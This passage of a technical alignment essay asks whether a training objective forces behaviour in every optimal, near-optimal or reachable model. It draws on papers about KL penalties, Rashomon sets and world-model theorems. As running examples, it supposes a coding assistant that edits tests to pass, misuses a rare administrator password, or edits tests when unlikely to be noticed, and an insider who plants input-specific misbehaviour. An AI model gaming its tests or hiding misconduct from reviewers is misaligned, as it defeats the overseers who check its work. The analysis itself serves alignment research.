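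Early stopping is not always equivalent to a penalty of this kind, even though a run that stops early stays near its starting point. The coding assistant that began with 40% honest work and 1% edits shows the difference. Editing earned 1 and honest work 0.95, so with the starting policy as reference, the penalized optimum has odds of honest work over editing equal to 40·e^(−0.05/β), which is below the starting value of 40 for every β. In the stopped run the odds rose above 40, so no value of β reproduces even the direction of change.

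### Do real runs reach the penalized optimum?

An argument from the effective objective also assumes that training reaches π* or comes near it. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*. Since π* is a reweighting of the reference model, they could estimate the highest average reward available at each distance from the reference model without training anything, by sampling its responses and weighting each one by exp(r/β). They compared real methods with this limit on two tasks, safety and summarization. Two standard training algorithms, PPO and GRPO (which compares a group of attempts at the same prompt, as Olmo 3's training did), achieved rewards well below this limit. Best-of-N, which draws N responses from the unchanged reference model and keeps the highest-scoring one, came close. The true limit may be higher than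 the estimate where the penalty is weak, because a modest sample will usually miss a one-in-a-million response with very high reward.

Part of the gap can come from limits on what the policy can represent. The formula for π* assumes a policy that can take any form, and Dymetman gives a small example in which the policy is restricted. The responses are strings of three digits, each 0, 1 or 2, and a string earns 1 if its first and last digits agree. The restricted policy chooses each digit by looking only at the one before, so it can't directly copy the first digit into the last place. As β shrinks, π* spreads over all nine valid strings in the reference model's proportions, with about 49% of the probability on the six whose middle digit differs from the other two. Dymetman trained the restricted policy on the same penalized objective, using gradient ascent with exact gradients, and at β =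 0.1 it put 97% of its probability on 000.

A different problem is that common software does not follow the gradient of J. Nobody can compute the divergence exactly for long texts, so programs estimate it from samples, and Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, examined what follows from the usual ways of doing so. One of them, which adds the plain log-ratio to the loss, has a gradient that averages zero. A developer who writes the penalty that way is on average training with no penalty at all. GRPO normally uses another estimate, whose gradient is also wrong on average. For a response of a single token, the expression Shah and colleagues give works out to the gradient of KL(π_ref‖π), the divergence with its two policies exchanged. The optimum is then

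π(y) = π_ref(y) / (1 − (r(y) − r̄)/β),

where r̄ is the policy's own average reward. In the one-in-a-million example at β = 0.1, this gives the rewarded response a probability of about 90%: with r̄ = 0.9, every other response keeps a tenth of its old probability. The textbook formula gave 2%. Ni and colleagues apply the textbook formula to GRPO and conclude that the method can only amplify what the base model already does with some frequency. That may be roughly right in practice, since a run can't learn from responses it never samples, but their formula is not the optimum of the penalty as GRPO usually implements it.

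GRPO also changes the strength of the penalty during the run, so the β in the configuration file is only a starting value. GRPO divides rewards by their spread within each group of attempts. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025) shows that as the policy settles on one answer and the spread shrinks, the penalty counts for less relative to the reward.

The optimum also explains differences between runs poorly. Jia and colleagues trained the same 8-billion-weight model, Qwen3-8B, with three combinations of reward size and β, for which the penalized optimum multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e^5000, e^2000 and e^200. Even the smallest of these factors is about 10^87, so on any training problem that the model sometimes solves, all three optima are correct practically every time. Yet the runs with larger factors reached a plateau earlier, while those with smaller factors learned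 more slowly and ended with lower accuracy. Accuracy was measured on held-out problems, which the formula does not cover, but the optimum still does not explain why some runs learned faster.

Comparisons between training methods support the same conclusion. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a policy on a fixed set of preferred and rejected responses, without reinforcement learning. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) prove that, under idealized assumptions, DPO has the same optimum as fitting a reward and then training on it with a KL penalty. Yet they report that methods that sample new responses during training do better in academic, industrial and open-source comparisons. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) identifies one way the two approaches can produce different policies. The DPO loss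 involves only the responses in its data set, so a policy that matches π* on those responses is optimal for the loss even if it differs from π* elsewhere.

*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) contains a useful piece of bookkeeping for such cases. The paper applies it to the chance that two responses coincide, but it works for the rate of any behaviour:

trained rate − desired rate = (trained rate − rate at π*) + (rate at π* − desired rate).

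Reasoning about the effective objective addresses only the second bracket, and the first can be large even when training nearly succeeds. Suppose that β = 0.001, that a pass earns a reward of 1, and that one in 22,000 of the reference model's passes comes from edited tests. The same fraction of π*'s passes then comes from edited tests. A policy that passes by editing every time, choosing among edits in the same proportions as π*, has a divergence from π* of log 22,000, or about 10. Its penalized reward is therefore only 0.001 × 10 = 0.01 below the best possible.

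## What is forced if every nearly optimal model counts?

Real models miss the optimum by at least as much as that test-editing assistant does, so an argument about them has to cover models that fall a little short. The obvious way is to count every model that does nearly as well as the best. Let ℓ* now be the lowest loss that models in the class 𝓜 can reach or approach. The near-optimal set at tolerance ε is

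S_ε = all M in 𝓜 with L(M) ≤ ℓ* + ε.

When the objective is a reward, the set contains every model that scores within ε of the highest value. The set has members even when no model is exactly optimal, as with the classifier on separable data, because for any ε above zero, some finite weights come within ε of the limit.

Statisticians came to the same set for their own reasons. In 2001 Leo Breiman noted that many models often fit a data set about equally well while relying on different variables. He called this the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film, in which four witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same encounter. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (Fisher, Rudin and Dominici, 2018) defines the Rashomon set formally and uses it to find the range of a property across all good models. The main property is reliance on a variable, defined as the model's loss when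 the variable is scrambled divided by its ordinary loss, so a value of 2 means that scrambling doubles the loss.

Fisher and colleagues applied the method to COMPAS, a proprietary system that US courts use to predict reoffending. They could not inspect COMPAS, so they worked out how much a model can rely on race or sex while still predicting COMPAS scores well. They concluded that race, sex and their potential proxies were probably not the dominant factors. People who reason from a training objective want to make the same kind of inference, from all models that perform this well to one they can't inspect. The COMPAS inference assumes, as Fisher and colleagues state, that their model class contains at least one good model that relies on those variables as much as COMPAS does.

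Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models*, added a measure of size, the Rashomon ratio: the volume of the near-optimal set divided by the volume of the whole class. They asked when a large set must contain a simple model. Size makes no difference to a claim that every near-optimal model shows some behaviour, because one exception refutes the claim however little volume it occupies.

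### Choices hidden in the definition

The loss can be an average over the whole distribution or over the data at hand. Fisher and colleagues call the resulting sets of models the population set and the empirical set, and the two can be very different. A situation with a probability of one in a million is missing from about 90% of data sets of 100,000 examples. When it is missing, a model's behavior in that situation doesn't affect its loss on the data, so the empirical set contains models with every possible behavior there, even at ε = 0.

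Researchers must also choose what to measure the tolerance from. They rarely know ℓ*, so they use a reference model, often the best one they have found. Fisher and colleagues allow it to be a flowchart already in use in an emergency room. If the reference model's loss is g above ℓ*, the models whose loss exceeds the reference's by at most ε are exactly the set S_(ε+g). This set is larger than the stated tolerance suggests, usually by an unknown amount.

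Counting every nearly optimal model requires choosing ε, which sets how much worse than the best a model can be and still count. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a survey of the field, reports that practitioners either pick a number or take a percentage of the best model's loss. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues, 2026) includes classifiers up to 10 percentage points less accurate than the best one. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate, 2026) allows a gap of 3 points and notes that the choice depends on the application.

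Those tolerances express how much accuracy a user would give up. A claim about a trained model needs a tolerance at least as large as that model's distance from the optimum, or the model won't be in the set. Under Kaplan and colleagues' formula, a language model that makes the best use of its compute budget stops training at a loss about 10% above the one it would eventually reach. If that eventual loss is 2, ε has to be at least about 0.2, which is a large tolerance.

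### The violation gap

How large can ε become before a behaviour B stops being forced? The answer is the violation gap:

γ = (the lowest loss that models lacking B can reach or approach) − ℓ*.

If ε is smaller than γ, B is forced, because any model that lacks B has a loss of at least ℓ* + γ, which is more than ℓ* + ε, so it is outside S_ε. If ε is larger than γ, B is not forced, because some models that lack B have losses as close to ℓ* + γ as we like, so at least one of them is in S_ε. If ε equals γ, B is forced only if no model that lacks B has a loss of exactly ℓ* + γ.

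In the example where one in every two hundred training problems has a defective test, the best assistant that never takes a shortcut earns 99.5% of the full reward, so the violation gap for taking a shortcut is 0.005. Every assistant within 0.004 of full reward must therefore take a shortcut on some defective problem.

The gap depends on the class of models as well as the objective. A larger class may contain a better model without B, which narrows the gap, or a better model with B, which lowers ℓ* and can widen it.

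Participants in alignment forums sometimes describe a good objective as one under which some aligned policy earns a higher average reward on the training distribution than any unaligned policy. Every optimal policy is then aligned, but whether every nearly optimal policy is aligned depends on the size of the lead. Leaving aside limits that no policy reaches, the description requires only that the violation gap for alignment be above zero. If the best aligned policy earns 0.900000 and the best unaligned one earns 0.899999, the objective fits the description, but a run that ends within 0.001 of the best reward could still produce an unaligned policy. A lead of 0.3 would rule that out.

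### Rare inputs

For behaviour in rare situations, the gap is usually tiny. Take a best model M* and a situation that arises with probability q. Let M′ be a model that copies M* everywhere else and does whatever we like in that situation. If the wrong act there costs at most Δ more than the right one, then

L(M′) − ℓ* ≤ qΔ.

So whenever qΔ ≤ ε, M′ belongs to S_ε, and the set permits any behaviour in that situation.

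Suppose the coding assistant comes across an administrator's password in one session in a million, and misusing it adds 1 to the loss for that session, as much as failing a whole problem. Then q = 0.000001 and Δ = 1, so an assistant that misuses the password every time has an excess loss of one millionth, a thousandth of the tolerance ε = 0.001. The assistant could misbehave in a thousand different situations, each as rare as this one, and still count as near-optimal.

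The argument works only if M′ is in the class. A linear model with few weights may be unable to change one rare response without disturbing common ones, and then the gap is larger than qΔ. Large networks can much more easily adjust their response to a rare input separately.

Developers can try to widen the gap by raising the penalty or by making the situation more common in training. Suppose that the wrong act always costs the full Δ and that M′ is in the class, so the gap is exactly qΔ:

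| Change to training | q | Δ | Violation gap | Good conduct forced at ε = 0.001? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.000001 | 1 | 0.000001 | No |
| Penalty 1,000 times as large | 0.000001 | 1,000 | 0.001 | No, the gap only equals the tolerance |
| Penalty 2,000 times as large | 0.000001 | 2,000 | 0.002 | Yes |
| Situation 2,000 times as common | 0.002 | 1 | 0.002 | Yes |
| Both 50 times as large | 0.00005 | 50 | 0.0025 | Yes |

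Only the product of frequency and penalty matters in this table, but a real run has limited examples. At its natural frequency, the situation probably never comes up in 100,000 sessions, in which case a penalty of 2,000 has no effect. At the higher frequency, it comes up about 200 times. Some training methods also cancel out a larger penalty. GRPO, for example, divides rewards by their spread, so if the penalty accounts for most of that spread, multiplying it by 2,000 changes the update very little.

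When Δ = 1 and ε = 0.001, oversampling, or making situations more common in training, can cover fewer than a thousand separate situations, because each must make up more than a thousandth of the training distribution. Developers also have to think of each situation and stage it. If the model can distinguish the staged version from the real one, they are two different situations, and the real one still has a probability of one in a million.

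### What a tolerance does force

Near-optimality limits how often a model misbehaves. Suppose that the best models choose the best act on every input and that every wrong act has a loss at least δ higher than the best act. A model that acts wrongly on a share p of inputs then has an excess loss of at least pδ, so p is at most ε/δ for any model in S_ε. With ε = 0.001 and δ = 1, a model in the set can act wrongly on at most one input in a thousand, which rules out an assistant that misbehaves in a tenth of its sessions.

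Near-optimality can also limit how much two models disagree, as Eaton, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Model Agreement via Anchoring*, show for numerical predictions scored by squared error. If two models miss the right answer by a and b, their average misses it by (a + b)/2, and

((a + b)/2)² = (a² + b²)/2 − (a − b)²/4.

The average model's loss is therefore D/4 below the mean of the two models' losses, where D is the models' average squared disagreement. If both losses are within ε of the best loss in the class and the average model is also in the class, its loss can't be lower than the best, so D ≤ 4ε.

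The average of two neural networks of size n is not usually a network of size n, but it is a network of size 2n. For such networks Eaton and colleagues prove

D ≤ 4(R_n − R_2n + ε),

where R_n is the best loss available at size n. So two near-optimal networks have to agree closely on average wherever doubling the size would bring little improvement. They don't have to be accurate: two poor models also agree if no average of poor models would do much better.

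This consequence of near-optimality is surprisingly general, but it doesn't rule out disagreement on rare inputs. If predictions lie between 0 and 1, ε = 0.001 and doubling the size gains nothing, D can be as large as 0.004. Two models could then give opposite answers on four inputs in a thousand. If they disagree completely on a one-in-a-million input, that adds a millionth to D.

### How different near-equal models are

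An older experiment shows how much models in the empirical set can differ on test data. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* recounts how Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately spoiled networks by adding a loss term that rewarded errors on held-out examples. The spoiled networks classified the training data almost perfectly but got less than 53% of the test data right, where guessing gives 50%. Ordinary training on the same task reached 98.5%. The spoiled networks' weights were usually close to those of the good ones.

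Those networks are near-optimal on the training data but far from optimal on the whole distribution, so they show only that the empirical set can contain terrible models. The relevant evidence for the population set comes from models that also do about equally well on new data. When such models give different predictions for the same case, researchers call this predictive multiplicity. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) uses bail decisions to explain two common measures of it. Ambiguity is the share of people who would get a different decision under at least one other model in the set. Discrepancy is the largest share of decisions that would change by switching to any single other model.

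Ambiguity can be much higher than discrepancy. In *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity*, Baltz, Hara and Aïvodji (2026) trained small networks on US census data to imitate another model. The networks predicted income, employment or whether people had moved house. The researchers then made 5,000 variants of each network at each of several settings by randomly switching off a few of its units. In the settings with the fewest units off, where the variants still closely matched the model they were imitating, ambiguity ranged from 20% to 100%. Discrepancy was 8 to 10% for income, about 4 to 5% for employment and close to zero for moving house.

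The task with almost no discrepancy had the highest ambiguity, 40 to 100%. Hardly any variant differed noticeably from the original network, yet at some settings every person got a different prediction from at least one variant. If each of 5,000 variants changes the prediction for one person in a thousand, each person's prediction changes five times on average, which is enough to reach everybody. The same reasoning applies to rare inputs. Each near-optimal model may depart from the best one on only a few of them, but those few differ from model to model, so near-optimality forces very little about the prediction on any rare input.

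*Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026) found much more agreement among models trained on data from prisons in Catalonia. Using 17,542 releases between 2010 and 2019, Singh and Castillo searched from ten random seeds for simple scoring rules that predict whether a person will return to prison for a new crime within five years. They kept rules whose training error was within 0.01 of the best rule from the same seed and whose error rates were similarly even across groups. This left 78 models with quite different coefficients. For the 1,881 people released in 2019, two randomly chosen models agreed on average about 91% of people, and all 78 agreed about nearly 70%. Most disagreements concerned people close to the threshold between the two predictions.

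Singh and Castillo also worked out a formula for how low agreement could have been. Models disagree most when their mistakes are spread evenly over different people. For 78 models that are each wrong about 35% of the time, the formula guarantees only about 54% agreement. That error rate is roughly that of the basic version of these rules on the test set. The observed agreement, 91%, is far higher because the models mostly made the same mistakes. One possible reason is that every model also had to treat groups similarly and could never lower a person's risk score for an adverse factor. Such requirements shrink the set of allowed models, which forces more of their predictions to agree.

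All these tasks are noisy, and models that make many mistakes can make them on different cases. Two classifiers that are each wrong on a share e of cases can disagree on at most 2e of the cases. An error rate of 35% therefore allows disagreement on up to 70% of cases, while an error rate of 0.1% allows it on at most 0.2%. Where the best models rarely make a mistake, near-optimal models have to agree on almost all common cases.

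Good models that agree also exist, and a developer can choose them. In *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set*, Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin (2026) started with 25 good models and repeatedly looked for pairs that disagreed. For each pair, they used validation data to find which model was worse in the disputed region, and corrected that model. On an income data set and a reoffending data set, this removed more than 99% of the cases where two models' probabilities differed by over 0.05. The accuracy of the models' average prediction changed by less than 1%. The objective alone doesn't force this agreement, because the original models are still in the near-optimal set.

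### Why nobody can list the set for a large network

For a few kinds of model, researchers can describe the whole set of near-optimal models. They can list every near-optimal sparse decision tree, and Haghighat and colleagues note that for linear models with squared error, the set is an ellipsoid around the best solution. Along a direction with curvature s, moving a distance d from the best weights adds ½sd² to the loss, so if the allowed excess loss is ε, the ellipsoid extends √(2ε/s) each way. If a feature equals 1 in every example, s = 1, and at ε = 0.001 its weight can move by 0.045. If the feature equals 1 in only one example in a million and is otherwise 0, s is one millionth and its weight can move by 45, which is another instance of the rare-input problem.

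The nearly optimal settings of a large network cannot be described this way. There are infinitely many of them, and the loss surface has no simple shape. Finding the highest or lowest value of a property over all these settings is at least as hard as minimizing the loss exactly, and Fisher and colleagues leave it as an open problem for neural networks. *Can we Agree?* (2023) describes computing the set of nearly optimal models as NP-hard, meaning that no efficient general method is known, and notes that people resort to sampling.

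The sampling method affects which models are found. Switching off units in a trained network produces only models close to that network. Banerjee and colleagues fine-tuned language models repeatedly with different random seeds and kept 100 for each task, a number they chose partly because of limits on their computing cluster. All the runs for a task started from the same pretrained model, and the sample can contain only models that this procedure produces.

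Frohnapfel and colleagues tested how well sampling models reveals disagreement among good models, using artificial data where they knew the right answer. Half of the points lay in a region where the labels were effectively random, so good models should have been evenly split there. The researchers trained 10,000 decision trees on the same 8,000 examples, varying the seed, depth and splitting rule. The trees behaved alike even in the random region, so the sample badly underestimated disagreement. A smaller sample of 200 trees, each trained on a different random draw of 800 of those examples, came much closer to the truth.

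Even a good sample can't establish that a behaviour is forced. If 78 independent draws all show it, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about 4% of models drawn the same way lack it, but a behaviour is forced only if no acceptable model lacks it, including models the method would never draw. Singh and Castillo describe their agreement figures as a property of their training procedure and leave open whether some acceptable model would reverse a given person's prediction, which takes a separate proof for each person to settle.

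Refuting a claim is much easier, because one can search for a counterexample by training a model to misbehave while keeping its loss low, as Goldstein's group did. A misbehaving model with a loss of ℓ* + 0.002 proves that the violation gap is at most 0.002. A failed search proves nothing, since a better search might have succeeded. For large networks, experiments can therefore give an upper bound on the gap, but a lower bound requires a mathematical argument.

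### Models that nobody would obtain

An obvious objection is that the set includes models that no ordinary training run would produce. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* makes this point with the spoiled networks. Bad solutions surrounded the training path, yet ordinary gradient descent reached a good one, and the bad ones appeared only when someone changed the loss to find them. So the existence of a near-optimal model that misuses passwords is weak evidence that a company's next model will do so.

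I find no good reply to this objection for someone forecasting an ordinary training run. Later definitions address it by counting only the models that training can produce, or by weighting models.

The complaint is weaker when somebody wants a bad model. Goldstein's group produced the spoiled networks by optimizing an altered loss, and an insider who could alter a company's loss might produce a model that passes the company's tests but misbehaves on a chosen input. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* is about what training finds when nobody interferes, so its argument doesn't cover this case.

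If every model in S_ε shows a behaviour, then so does any model that training produces with a loss within ε of the best. This result holds even if S_ε includes models that training can't produce, since they only make it harder to prove. Theorems about all low-regret agents, meaning agents that do almost as well as the best available one, are results of this kind.

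## What has been proved about all nearly optimal agents?

Several researchers have proved that any agent that performs well enough must contain information about how its environment responds to its actions. Their proofs hold for any architecture and training method.

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) studies agents in a Markov decision process with finitely many states. Fixed transition probabilities determine where each action leads, and the agent always sees its current state and can get from any state to any other. The agent gets a goal instead of a reward, and the same agent has to handle many different goals. The simplest goals are to reach some state or take some action now, at the next time step or eventually. Longer goals put several of these simple goals in order, and an either-or goal lets the agent succeed by completing any one of several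 sequences. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine, or find an engineer and then report the fault. The depth of a goal, n, is the number of simple goals in its longest sequence.

An agent has failure rate δ if, for every goal of depth up to n, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. If the best agent succeeds at a goal 60% of the time, an agent with δ = 0.1 succeeds at least 54% of the time.

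Richens and colleagues define a world model as a list of estimates of all the transition probabilities. They prove that anyone who can give the agent goals and watch its first action can work out such a list, so the agent's policy must contain that information.

### How choices reveal probabilities

Suppose the coding assistant can rerun a flaky test, which passes at random with probability P. Its goal is either to press a left button and then get at most k passes in ten reruns, or to press a right button and then get more than k. The assistant can't influence the number of passes, so its best choice is the button for the more likely outcome.

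If P = 0.3, the chance of at most two passes is 38% and the chance of at most three is 65%. The best agent therefore presses right when k = 2 and left when k = 3. An observer who doesn't know P can raise k from zero, see that the agent first presses left at k = 3, and estimate P as 3/10.

A less competent agent gives a less precise estimate. With δ = 0.5, it may choose the less likely outcome whenever that outcome is at least half as likely as the other. It can press either button when k is 2 or 3. The odds are 85 to 15 in favour of the right button when k = 1, and in favour of the left when k = 4, so its choice is fixed in both cases. It therefore first presses left when k is 2, 3 or 4, and the estimate falls between 0.2 and 0.4.

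More reruns sharpen the estimate, because the share of passes settles closer to P. Each rerun adds two steps to the goal and the button adds one, so 50 reruns make a goal of depth 101. Using Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a random quantity lands far from its average, Richens and colleagues show that

error in the estimate of P ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

| Goal depth n | Failure rate δ | True probability P | Error at most | Error as a share of P |
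|---|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.075 | 15% |
| 101 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.22 | 45% |
| 1,001 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.071 | 14% |
| 101 | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.0047 | 470% |
| 10,001 | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.00047 | 47% |

Longer goals can make up for a high failure rate. An agent with δ = 0.9 may pick the wrong button only if the wrong outcome is at least a tenth as likely as the right one. With hundreds of reruns, that happens only when k is close to the expected number of passes.

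For P = 0.001 and n = 101, the bound allows an error of nearly five times P. This is only an upper limit, so it doesn't prove that an agent can be ignorant of rare transitions, but a direct calculation does for these bets. An event with probability 0.001 has about a 95% chance of never happening in 50 tries, so the agent should bet on "at most k" for every k, including zero. It should make the same bets if the event is impossible or has any probability up to 1.2%. An agent can therefore be good at these bets without knowing whether a rare transition can happen at all.

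How much an agent must know depends on which goals it has to be good at, and other bets would require it to know more. Suppose the environment also contains a fair coin, and the goal offers a choice between one try at the rare event and several heads in a row. Nine heads in a row have a probability of about 0.002, and eleven about 0.0005. An agent with δ = 0.1 has to choose nine heads over the rare event, and the rare event over eleven heads. From these choices, an observer can infer that P is between about 0.0004 and 0.0022. Richens and colleagues assume competence at all goals of depth up to n, including these, but their proof uses only bets of the first kind.

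Some goals do not require this kind of knowledge. Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent is competent only at goals it must achieve at the next step, even an exactly optimal policy implies no bound on any transition probability. For example, to choose the command more likely to make a test pass, the assistant only has to rank the commands, so it makes the same choice whether their chances of success are 0.3 and 0.2 or 0.9 and 0.8.

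### Relaxing the assumptions

If an agent always fails at even one goal, δ equals 1 and the bound is useless. Richens and colleagues tested whether the recovery method still works in that case. They generated a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions and trained agents on records of random behaviour in it, using longer records to produce more capable agents. At every depth they tested, the agents failed completely at some goals. A simplified version of the method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error. That error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n was the greatest depth at which an agent's average failure rate was at most 0.04.

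*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) proves a theorem about average regret that fits this result and also covers agents that choose at random. Suppose the two outcomes in a bet have chances of 0.75 and 0.25, and the agent picks the worse one with probability w. Its success rate is then 0.75 − 0.5w, so its regret, measured as a share of the best success rate, is two thirds of w. If its average regret on such bets is at most 0.01, it chooses wrongly at most 1.5% of the time. Mistakes on nearly even bets add very little regret, so low regret doesn't rule out frequent mistakes there, but with many tries only a small share of the bets are nearly even.

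For one convenient choice of a constant in Nayebi's proof, t tries and an average regret of r give

average error ≤ √(3/t) + 1.5r + a term of order 1/t.

With 10,000 tries and an average regret of 0.01, the first two terms add up to about 0.03. More tries shrink the first term but not the second. Under the stricter assumption, by contrast, longer goals could make the error arbitrarily small. An average can also hide large individual errors. An environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 2,000 transition probabilities, so the average error could be 0.01 even if 20 of them were completely wrong.

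The choice of bets still matters in this version. If almost every bet has the same right answer, an agent that always gives that answer has low regret and needs no other knowledge. Nayebi therefore requires a reasonable share of clear-cut bets on each side.

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, still required agents to be competent at every goal but allowed them to choose at random, provided δ is below one half. This limit is needed because an agent that chooses a button by tossing a coin wins half its bets without knowing anything, which is at least half the best possible rate. Cifuentes also showed that two-sequence goals are enough, such as a choice between r successes in a row and s failures in a row. With these goals, the error for agents that don't choose at random falls about as fast as (log n)/n.

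Cifuentes's result also covers agents that can't see which state they are in. It holds for them because the goals have no deadline, so an agent can wander at random until it reaches the right state and needs knowledge only for its first choice. If the goals instead described what the agent observes, and every state looked the same, an optimal agent would not need to know any transition probability.

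### When the environment changes

In an earlier paper, *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) kept the task fixed and varied the environment. Their agent makes one decision from partial information, and a known utility function scores the result. One of their examples is a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have received a treatment with uncertain effects. The agent is told what has changed but can't retrain. It must come within δ of the best available utility after any intervention from a large class, and after any random mixture of those interventions.

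Richens and Everitt proved that such an agent's policy determines an approximate causal model of all the variables that influence the utility. The model specifies which variables affect which, and how strongly. Its error grows in proportion to δ when δ is small, and it may omit weak causal links.

This proof also looks for the point at which the agent changes its decision. Suppose that after one intervention, prescribing a drug is better than not prescribing it by x, and after another it is worse by y. If the first intervention happens with probability q and the second otherwise, prescribing has an average advantage of

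qx − (1 − q)y,

which is zero when q = y/(x + y). If the best agent switches at q = 0.25, then x is three times y. An agent with regret up to δ may switch in the wrong place, but only where the advantage or disadvantage is at most δ, so its switching point is off by at most δ/(x + y). With enough comparisons of this kind, an observer can reconstruct the causal model.

The theorem holds for almost all environments. The exceptions are finely balanced, such as one where a variable changes how spread out the outcomes are but not their average, and so never affects the best decision. A more serious restriction is that the agent's decision must not change the environment, which excludes most of what a coding assistant does. But the theorem shows that the agent must have knowledge that the 2025 result does not require. If two variables change at the same time, a table of transition probabilities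 usually can't show which one affects the other, but an agent that copes with interventions on both must contain that information.

Both results assume that the agent is told what it needs to know about its situation. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption. Its agent knows its goal but has to work out from experience which of several environments it is in. The agent's actions can also affect the environment. Yamin and colleagues note that Ceriscioli and Mohan extended the causal theorem to this case in 2025. Suppose two environments require different actions in the same state. An agent with the same memory contents in both would choose each action with the same probability in both, so it would do badly in at least one. Yamin and colleagues prove that any agent close enough to optimal in both environments must have different memory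 contents in each when it reaches that state. To reconstruct transition probabilities from the memory, they also have to assume that the memory is enough to predict how well each action would do on extra goals designed to test one-step predictions.

Yamin and colleagues illustrate this with ForkWorld, a corridor leading to a fork where the agent must go up or down to reach its goal. In one version, the up and down controls are swapped. An agent without memory succeeded only 19% of the time, less than the 50% it could get by committing to a guess, because it often dithered at the fork. Agents with memory that had to discover the version for themselves succeeded 75 to 88% of the time. Yamin and colleagues also tried to predict from the agents' internal states whether the controls were swapped. On the first visit to the fork, their predictions were right 48% of the time, no better than chance,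 because nothing in the corridor reveals the answer. After the agents had tried one arm and come back, the predictions were right 97 to 100% of the time for agents with memory and 50% of the time for the one without.

The theorem covers no agents in ForkWorld because of the first visit. It compares an agent with the best policy for each version separately, and that policy turns the right way the first time. An agent that has to discover the version cannot come close enough to this standard in both versions. The later visits illustrate the theorem's idea, but they are not an instance of it.

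Nayebi has a similar theorem about memory that avoids this problem by comparing the agent with the best bet available given its own history. Suppose the right bets after two histories are opposite, and each would win 75% of the time. If the agent's memory is the same after both histories, its regret averages at least one third across them, however it bets.

### Why competence at many tasks forces more

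An optimal policy for a single task can reveal very little about its environment. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, consider a policy that is exactly optimal for one reward function and always takes the same action in a given state. If all environments are equally likely beforehand, learning the optimal policy gives an observer exactly

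(number of states) × log₂(number of actions)

bits of information about the environment. For 20 states and 5 actions, that is about 46 bits, which is also the amount needed to write the policy down. The environment has 1,900 independent transition probabilities, so the policy leaves most of what there is to know about them open.

An agent that accepts goals is a much larger object, because it has a policy for every goal. For each goal ψ, let S_ψ be the set of agents whose chance of achieving ψ is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. Richens and colleagues assume that the agent belongs to all of these sets. Each bet on the flaky test excludes agents that would choose wrongly at one value of k, and only agents whose choices reveal roughly the right P remain after all the bets.

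Low average loss on one training objective is a much weaker condition because an agent can meet it while doing very badly on any small enough share of the goals, as with rare inputs. In the environment with 20 states, there are 102,000 goals that bet on 50 tries of a transition, one for each transition and each k from 0 to 50. If training draws them equally often, an agent that always fails at one goal and is perfect at the rest has an average regret of about 0.00001, but its failure rate δ is 1.

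### Do trained systems meet the condition?

These papers don't establish that any large language model meets their conditions, and their experiments use small artificial environments. Checking would be hard because δ is measured against the best possible agent, and for most real tasks nobody knows how well that agent would do. A success rate does put an upper limit on δ for a single task. If an assistant completes a task 60% of the time, its δ on that task is at most 0.4, because the best agent can't succeed more than 100% of the time. But a benchmark score of 90% could mean that the assistant always completes nine out of ten tasks and never completes the tenth, which makes δ equal to 1 if the tenth task is possible.

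The average version is easier to test. Nayebi suggests a method that might work on frontier systems, in which the agent repeatedly chooses between betting on an event and betting on a lottery with known odds. With K evenly spaced lotteries and an average regret of r, the average squared error in the recovered probabilities is at most 2r + 1/(4K²). For ten lotteries and an average regret of 0.01, this bound is 0.0225, which means a typical error of at most 0.15. But to measure the regret, testers need to know how likely the events really are. When they don't, they have to assume the agent is as competent as it was on events they could check.

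Even an agent that met every condition would only have to contain certain information. Richens and colleagues point out that their theorem does not show that the agent uses its world model to plan. It also does not show what the agent wants, because the method infers the environment from the agent's choices and a known goal. Inferring an unknown goal would require a known environment instead. Richens and Everitt also prove that an accurate causal model is enough to find good decisions for any utility function over the same variables, so agents with different goals could use the same model. For example, a coding assistant that is competent at enough goals involving edited tests might have to contain the probability that a reviewer notices an edit. An assistant that never edits a test unless told to could meet that requirement, and so could one that edits tests whenever it expects to get away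 with it.

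## What is forced if only models that training can produce count?

The theorems about low-regret agents hold for every architecture and training method, so they can't depend on what developers know about their own training runs. An argument about the reachable set, which is the set of models that a stated training procedure can output, can include that knowledge. It also excludes near-optimal models that the procedure would never produce.

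Defining this set takes much more than an objective. For the coding assistant, we also have to specify the network's architecture and size, the training problems, the optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights), the step size, and the allowed starting weights, data orders and stopping times. Any of these can matter as much as the reward. For example, if the company may stop a run after zero steps, the set includes every allowed starting model, and these models have hardly any behaviour in common.

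A claim about the reachable set is therefore about a procedure rather than an objective. "This reward forces test editing" becomes "this procedure, run with this reward, always ends at an assistant that edits tests", and a company that changes its optimizer has to establish the claim again. Hubinger separated the objective from the optimizer to avoid this dependence. However, the claim about the procedure can be true even when the objective permits both behaviours, and even when no run comes near the optimum.

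### Starting from zero

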